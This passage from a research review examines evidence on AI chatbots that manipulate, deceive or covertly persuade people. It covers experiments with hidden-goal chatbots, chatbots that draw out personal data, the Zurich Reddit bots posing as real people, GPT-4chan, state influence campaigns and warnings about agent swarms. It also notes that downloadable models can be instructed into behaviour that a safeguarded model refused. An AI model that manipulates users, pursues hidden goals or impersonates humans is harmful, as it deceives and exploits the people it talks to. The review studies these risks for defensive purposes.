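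*The Hidden Puppet Master* describes an earlier trial, from 2025, in which Sabour and colleagues also found that chatbots with hidden goals pushed people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Giving the chatbots explicit psychological strategies made them only slightly more effective.

Simulated conversations let the DeepMind researchers use more adversarial instructions and collect more policy replies, and helped them check the judge against human annotators. The chatbot used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the simulated ones behaved differently. A synthetic corpus of manipulative dialogue may therefore contain more open manipulation than the same model would use on a real person.

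The results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. The study didn't cover companionship or romance, where a manipulative chatbot might have much more influence.

### How tactics change over a conversation

Annotators usually label a conversation as a whole, which hides the order of events. *CogManip* looks at individual turns instead. It tests 13 models in 1,000 situations, such as planning a career or seeking emotional support. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays a user with a particular personality and weaknesses for four turns, and the same model then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics.

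The tactics followed a rough sequence. Early on, models tended to blur the issue, agree too readily or reframe the user's view of the problem. Fabrication and false claims of authority were most common in the middle. Emotional blackmail and attempts to encourage dependence came mainly towards the end.

The greatest loss of resistance was associated with less common tactics. A separate score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the simulated user kept an independent view. Each extra point for faked authority was associated with a drop of about 0.13 in that score, compared with 0.03 for flattering feedback, which was far more common. A monitoring system that checked only for common tactics might miss the more harmful ones.

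The link between tactics and resistance should be treated cautiously, because GPT-4o played the user and no person took part. Emotional blackmail had one of the strongest associations with the simulated user giving in, while appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success among real people in the DeepMind study. The tactics aren't identical, but the contrast may mean that GPT-4o is easier to pressure than people are.

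*CogManip* also shows that a model's training affects how much instructions change its manipulation. DeepSeek-V3.2 encouraged dependence and used emotional blackmail more when told to pursue a particular outcome, and less when told to respect the user's autonomy. Neither instruction made much difference to how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4, a more capable model. So greater ability doesn't automatically make a model more manipulative, although four of the five models with the highest general ratings were also the four most manipulative.

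### Predicting belief change

A platform that detects a tactic learns little about which conversations change people's minds. *The Hidden Puppet Master* studied 1,035 people in the UK and US who asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday topics such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. In some conditions, the chatbot had a hidden goal that was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

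The researchers applied manipulation and persuasion measures from earlier work to these conversations, and almost none was clearly related to how far people's beliefs moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Most of the measures were designed to recognise manipulative language rather than predict changes in belief, so the test wasn't entirely fair to them. It also ignored the direction of movement, so a person whose beliefs moved away from the chatbot's advice counted as much as one whose beliefs moved towards it.

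Language models did better when the researchers asked them directly to predict each person's final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Giving them the person's background and personality mostly didn't help. GPT-4o did best, but its typical error was still 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change every time.

This matters for the release dispute because a reward model for persuasion also has to predict belief change. The models here could do so to some extent without training on outcome-labelled dialogue, which slightly weakens the claim that a misuser needs such data. However, they were given the user's starting belief and the finished conversation, including the user's reactions. A user who ends by thanking the chatbot for changing their mind is easy to classify. A reward model has a much harder task because it has to compare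 possible replies before the user reacts.

The researchers published their dataset of conversations with real people, labelled by outcome. It has less than 2% as many conversations as were used to train the reward model in the 2025 political persuasion experiments, so it is probably too small to train a good reward model on its own.

### Drawing out personal information

A chatbot can do harm without changing anyone's opinion, for example by getting people to reveal personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of twelve chatbots, all built on downloadable models. Three were ordinary assistants. The other nine had instructions to collect personal information by asking openly, by giving help first, or by giving help along with sympathy and reassurance.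 Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards.

More than 90% of the people who talked to the data-collecting chatbots disclosed personal data. When the researchers instead used a form that asked for the information in return for a more personalised chat, only 24% of people disclosed any. The chatbots mostly collected less sensitive details, such as age, hobbies and country, but some people revealed their income or health conditions.

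The sympathetic chatbots collected less information than the ones that asked openly or gave help first, although the paper's abstract describes the sympathetic approach as the most effective. But participants didn't mind the sympathetic chatbots, trusted them about as much as the ordinary assistants, and were no more likely to report giving them false information. The researchers confirmed false details from 40 people, of whom 33 had talked to a chatbot that asked openly or gave help first and only four to a sympathetic one. The sympathetic chatbots may well be more dangerous overall, because more of what they collected was true and their users had less reason to be wary.

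The participants were paid to take part in a short study on a university's website, so they may have been more trusting than usual. Romance and investment frauds often develop over weeks or months and end in a request for money, so one brief chat is weak evidence of how well a chatbot could carry them out.

### How much one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of what current chatbots can do in open argument, by comparing them with skilled people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people in all. In three of them, participants discussed a UK policy by text with a person or an AI, and rated the policy before and after, as in the 2025 political persuasion experiments. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters among them chose the topics and did paid research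 in advance. The AI models were instructed to persuade by providing information. The table shows how far each persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
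| AI limited to human message length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and it did no better than the coached debaters. This result is more reassuring about social bots, which would look odd if they posted 300 words every few seconds, than about chatbots, whose users expect long, instant answers.

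In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers normally speak to people, so text may not have suited them. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also very different from handing over savings.

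None of this has to involve manipulation, but it shows how a dishonest chatbot could succeed. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. *Just the Facts* (2026)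 found that debunking worked much less well when the chatbot couldn't use evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

These results suggest that false facts work better for a manipulative chatbot than emotional pressure. But in the 2025 political persuasion experiments, telling a model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive. This is probably because policy questions have plenty of true arguments on both sides, while the case for a false conspiracy theory depends much more on invention.

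The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Fading matters much less for fraud than for politics, because a fraudster needs only one payment.

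### Covert argument over eight weeks

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and usually gave it their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

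Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. With about a thousand people in each group, the margin of error on a simple comparison would be larger than the covert effect, so that effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

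Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. That seems right for people who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of exposure, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject arose, and most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often.

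Other experiments suggest that secrecy isn't why the covert chatbot had so little effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade reduced its effect by an estimated two points or more on each of 60 UK policy issues. *Just the Facts* found no clear reduction from a similar warning about a chatbot that debunked conspiracy theories, but its margin of error doesn't rule out a reduction of up to about six points. So hiding a chatbot's purpose should, if anything, make it more persuasive in any given conversation. The covert chatbot probably had little effect because it seldom had the chance to argue at length.

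The result is therefore weaker evidence about subjects that people do discuss with chatbots at length. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening about loneliness, or asks an assistant how to invest a pension, gives it the kind of opportunity to manipulate them that the economic policy chatbot lacked.

### What instructions achieve without training

Most of the chatbots in these experiments were general-purpose models following written instructions. The DeepMind team and the teams led by Contro, Zhan, Costello and Hackenburg didn't fine-tune a persuasive chatbot on a published corpus. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research that found that prompting was the main way to build malicious AI applications, because it is simpler and cheaper than training.

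Withholding synthetic conversations would therefore have prevented none of the effects in these studies. To justify controls on a corpus, someone would have to show that training on it appreciably improves an agent that can already out-argue elite debaters when given good instructions.

The results also make collections labelled with manipulation tactics seem less risky. On policy questions, a chatbot instructed to use such tactics used them more than three times as often but was no more successful. Nobody has directly tested whether training a model to imitate the tactics would have a similar result. It probably would, though the health and finance experiments make this less certain.

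Someone whose model refuses to help with misuse may not need training data to get around the refusal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories for Costello and colleagues, but Zhan and colleagues got the behavior they wanted from downloadable models as small as seven billion parameters, with instructions alone.

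## Social bots in group discussions and on real platforms

A bot in a group discussion can make an opinion look more common than it is, which a chatbot in a private conversation can't do. There is some evidence that this influences people. Most known operators have prompted commercial models or relied largely on human work, and in the two best-documented cases where somebody trained a bot on conversation data, the data came from real people.

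### What a group adds

Suppose ten people are arguing about a housing development, five on each side. If one operator adds three bot accounts that oppose it, readers see eight opponents and five supporters. About 62% of participants then appear to oppose the development, even if the bots' arguments are weak.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe two reasons why a majority can sway people. People may treat others' opinions as evidence of what is true (informational influence), or they may agree in order to fit in (normative influence).

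Informational influence, or treating other people's opinions as evidence, is reasonable when those people have judged independently. Suppose an undecided reader sees five commenters agree, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judged independently, the odds that they are right are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the reader should be 88% confident. If one operator wrote all five comments, they count as one opinion at most, and the reader should be no more than 60% confident.

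Bots can also support one another, for example by praising each other's comments. Each bot has to choose whom to answer. It might encourage a hesitant supporter and ignore the strongest opponent. A corpus that records whom each message addresses might help a bot learn to make such choices.

### One person facing several agents

Song and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on whether a group of AI agents can put social pressure on a person. They analysed results from 93 people randomly assigned to talk with one, three or five agents. Each person discussed whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The agents agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other. The researchers told all participants that the agents were AI.

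All three groups heard the same arguments. In one group a single agent presented them all, and in the other two, three or five agents took turns. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of speakers and not from how much they said.

Participants rated their views from 1 to 6 before and after the conversations. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. The gap of 0.67 points is about 13% of the scale's range, or 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But each group had only about 30 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.1 points. The number of agents made a clear difference only when the topic was video games, and there was no sign of an effect when it was self-driving cars.

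Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. The five-agent group was about seven years younger on average, but Song and colleagues found younger people easier to influence, so age doesn't explain why the extra agents didn't increase persuasion. Perhaps five agents in a row felt like an obvious attempt at pressure.

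When the agents already agreed with the participant, five agents made people's views more extreme by 0.58 points, compared with 0.13 for three agents and 0.25 for one. Only the difference between five and three was statistically significant. This odd pattern may partly be due to chance because the study was so small.

Covert bots could well have a larger effect, because people who think five agents are human have more reason to count them as five independent opinions than people who know they are talking to AI. On the other hand, participants had to sit through the agents' arguments, while a reader on a real forum can scroll past them.

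The agents recited prepared arguments, and OpenAI's GPT-4 added only short reactions to what the participant said. So the pressure they created didn't depend on anything a model might learn from a corpus of group conversations.

### GPT-4chan

The clearest precedent for turning a published conversation corpus into a social bot dates from 2022. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) had released the corpus, which contains 134.5 million posts in more than 3.3 million threads from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The board is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories.

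4chan threads are multi-party conversations, and users can reply to a post by citing its number, so the data often shows who replied to whom. 4chan deletes old threads, and Papasavva and colleagues released the data partly because it is difficult to collect. They hoped other researchers would use it to train classifiers and study how information spreads between platforms. Their discussion of ethics covers the risk of identifying anonymous users, but not the risk that someone could train a bot on the data.

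Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model anyone could download, on the corpus and had bots post its output on the same board. The Gradient reports that the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 within 24 hours. Kilcher said the 15,000 made up more than 10% of the board's posts that day. This is plausible, because the board averaged about 112,000 posts a day while Papasavva and colleagues were collecting data, and 15,000 would be 13% of that.

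Users were confused at first, but soon concluded that they were dealing with a bot because it posted so often and in so many threads. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) reports that Kilcher then made some adjustments and sent the bots back in. The bots' behaviour revealed them as bots more than their writing did, and a more patient operator could have posted less to avoid detection.

Kilcher also put the trained model on Hugging Face, which started a dispute much like the one over conversation data. KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, contains the main arguments. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, did not object to building and testing the model, but thought people should have to register and describe their research before downloading it, as they do for some medical data. Kilcher asked her to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and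 freely available models such as GPT-2 did not.

Kilcher's reply argues from marginal risk, and The Gradient's answer is fairly convincing. GPT-J could have produced hate speech too, but Kilcher had already tuned it and published the code for running it on a server. That would help someone who could program but knew little about AI. He didn't release the bots' code, and he argued that most websites' login requirements would stop others from copying his method.

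Hugging Face first kept the model available with warnings and turned off the tool for trying it on the website. It then quickly released a feature for restricting access, and soon afterwards disabled downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and somebody had put a copy on the Internet Archive. Percy Liang of Stanford and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by early July.

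The critics mostly objected to the bots and the model, not to the corpus. But Vee asks whether the researchers who collected the posts share responsibility, and notes that their dataset was still free to download.

GPT-4chan shows that somebody can use a published corpus against the community it came from, for a purpose its makers didn't discuss. But it is weaker evidence about synthetic data. The corpus was valuable because it contained millions of real posts in the forum's own slang, many of which 4chan had since deleted. A synthetic corpus lacks that advantage. Also, no one measured whether the bots changed what users believed or did.

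### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They measured the bots' success with real users without asking those users for permission. Posters on the forum give a "delta" to a comment they find convincing.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, describes three versions of the bot. The first used models that were given only the post. The second was also given the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from their posting history. Both used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The third used a GPT-4o model that the team had fine-tuned on earlier comments that won deltas. In every case, the software generated 16 drafts and a model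 selected one to post.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models with personal information | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Prompted models without it | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Model fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The fine-tuned bot did about half as well as the prompted ones. If the team divided the 478 posts in its results about evenly, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the fine-tuned bot and the prompted bot without personal information about 4% of the time. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that imitating successful conversations barely helped a chatbot persuade people. Here, imitation may even have made the bot less persuasive, since it learned from people whose comments usually persuade less than a prompted model's do.

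The prompted and fine-tuned bots aren't directly comparable, however, because the prompted bots could draw on three models and the fine-tuned one used only GPT-4o. The team also excluded from the results more than half of the 1,061 posts it commented on, because they were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete posts after certain kinds of reply, the exclusions could have distorted the rates.

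The bots' advantage over human users is also probably smaller than it looks, because the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones, while the bots posted only the best of 16 drafts. Still, the prompted bots outperformed at least 96% of the forum's most experienced persuaders.

The team reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But as with GPT-4chan, convincing text didn't keep the accounts from attracting attention. Reddit had already removed some of them for breaking its terms by the time the researchers told the moderators about the accounts.

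Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments after the forum's moderators released them. They used a language model to label the tactics and found that about 65% of the comments claimed first-hand experience, which a bot can't have, and 75% cited outside sources. Another 93% figure, for comments containing disagreement or correction, is unsurprising because the forum's rules require direct replies to challenge the original post. The released comments aren't labelled with the version of the bot that wrote them, so nobody can check whether fine-tuning made the bot invent more or fewer experiences.

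In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that the researchers had neither asked the moderators nor obtained users' consent. The bots had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also said that the researchers' ethics commission had approved values-based arguments, but the researchers had switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again.

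The researchers replied that they had reviewed every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, arguing that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. It also said that its ethics committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers then decided not to publish.

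The study was never peer reviewed, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers. They are still the best available comparison of trained and prompted bots among people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

The episode also provides an argument for sharing data. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum's posts. The moderators cited this as a more ethical way to do the research. Stored conversations can't show how a live user would respond to a new argument, but they let researchers study persuasion without deceiving anyone.

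### Known operations

The people behind real influence operations and scams rarely explain their methods, so outsiders have to infer them. An early example is the fox8 botnet, a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that researchers described in 2023. The accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. They used ChatGPT to write posts and supported one another, at least crudely, by replying to and sharing each other's messages.

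The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* explains that the botnet's accounts were detectable because they were coordinated, but the text classifiers of the time couldn't tell them from human accounts. The operators didn't need a training corpus because ChatGPT could already write what they wanted.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two newer campaigns. One was a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content.

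They did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. But Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. An operator who can hire real people to join a debate in good faith may not need convincing bots.

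The other campaign was Iranian. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk. This was the part of either campaign that most resembled social bots, but Antoniuk reports that the comments seemed to attract little attention.

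OpenAI has strong evidence that these operators prompted ChatGPT, because it can see what people ask its models to do. But it can't see what they did with other software, so it might never have known if the Iranian group had also been running a fine-tuned model on its own computers.

Much less is known about the network that X reported in August 2026. X said it had identified about 200,000 fake accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of them had posted about American data centres, for example by blaming them for higher electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing. It isn't clear that the operators used a language model, let alone trained one.

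OpenAI had earlier banned a separate group of accounts, also probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write material against data centres. The users prompted ChatGPT in Chinese and often asked for English text. Nobody has shown that the same people ran the network on X.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked internal documents seem to show the Chinese company GoLaxy using generative AI to build influence operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. Lawfare describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says GoLaxy's public AI platform works with DeepSeek-R1.

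A company with that much data and a downloadable model like DeepSeek-R1 could train its own bots. But profiling targets isn't the same as training a model on their conversations, and companies may exaggerate what their products can do in internal documents. If GoLaxy did train a model, it would have had little need for synthetic data because it already had so much data from real people.

### The warning about swarms

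In 2026, researchers warned in the journal Science that operators could soon run swarms of AI agents. Each account in a swarm would have a lasting identity and memory, and the accounts would coordinate and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. A swarm could join many communities at once and make each believe that a consensus was forming within it.

Walulya (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are yet running influence operations at scale, though the abilities they would need are improving. Walulya's definition of a swarm excludes centrally managed operations in which people use AI to write content and fake personas, so the Russian and Iranian campaigns probably don't qualify. Neither does fox8, since nothing suggests that its accounts adapted on their own.

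The warning about what could happen is compatible with the finding about what is known to have happened. An effective swarm would be hard to find, so the lack of clear evidence is only moderately reassuring.

A swarm might not need much published data. Once its accounts were active, it could track which of its comments drew replies, approval or anger, and adjust accordingly. These reactions are crude outcome labels, but they come from the real audience and take the operator almost no extra effort to collect. A released corpus could help a swarm get started, but would probably matter less as the swarm collected its own results.

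Languages with little training data may be an exception. Writing about how automated influence might develop in Mali and Ethiopia, Walulya argues that a shortage of African-language data could limit attackers but also weaken defences. A good conversation corpus in such a language could therefore help both attackers and defenders more than another English one would. If its makers judged the added risk from experience with English, they would probably underestimate it, and they might also underestimate the benefit to moderators.

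DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. In one of DiResta's examples, Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, an internal task that does not involve conversation with the public.

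Opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University discuss Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories through paid influencers. They tracked 11 stories that claimed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife had made extravagant purchases. Each story included a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts on X about him that used the word before and after the story appeared.

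On average, about 8% of the posts about Zelenskyy in the week after a story's release concerned that story. This measures attention rather than belief, since people who mock or debunk a story also mention it. The 11 stories were well documented, so they may have been more successful than most. But the result shows that a campaign can take over a noticeable part of a conversation by recruiting influencers with real followers, without needing bots that converse well.

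### Whether anyone has used a released synthetic corpus

None of these cases is known to have involved a released synthetic corpus. The table shows how the operators appear to have produced their text.

| Case | Method | Training data | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Fine-tuned a downloadable model | Published corpus of real forum posts | Kilcher's own account |
| Zurich experiment | Prompted two versions and fine-tuned a third | Real comments that won deltas | The team's draft |
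| fox8 | Prompted ChatGPT | None known | Researchers' analysis of the accounts |
| Russian and Iranian campaigns | Prompted ChatGPT | None known | OpenAI's view of its own service |
| Network on X | Unknown | Unknown | A brief statement from X |
| GoLaxy | Apparently generated personas with AI | Unknown, but it collected real people's data | Leaked documents |

This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The two confirmed cases of someone training a model are known because the people responsible disclosed it. An operator who wanted to stay hidden wouldn't do that, and a model's training data can rarely be identified from the text of a post unless the data was watermarked.

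The number of cases is also small. Four of the operations definitely used ChatGPT: fox8, the Russian and Iranian campaigns, and the accounts that OpenAI banned over data centres. If a quarter of all operations trained their own models, a random sample of four would still include none of those about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). These four also weren't a random sample, because OpenAI mostly catches people who use its models.

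Even so, it seems unlikely that many operators have relied on released synthetic conversations. Prompting has been good enough for most of their purposes, and Kilcher and the Zurich team had real posts to train on. The most likely exception is an operator who trains small models to save money and downloads whatever conversation data is convenient. Investigators who gain access to an operation's files or servers could clarify this by reporting which model it ran and what data the model was trained on.
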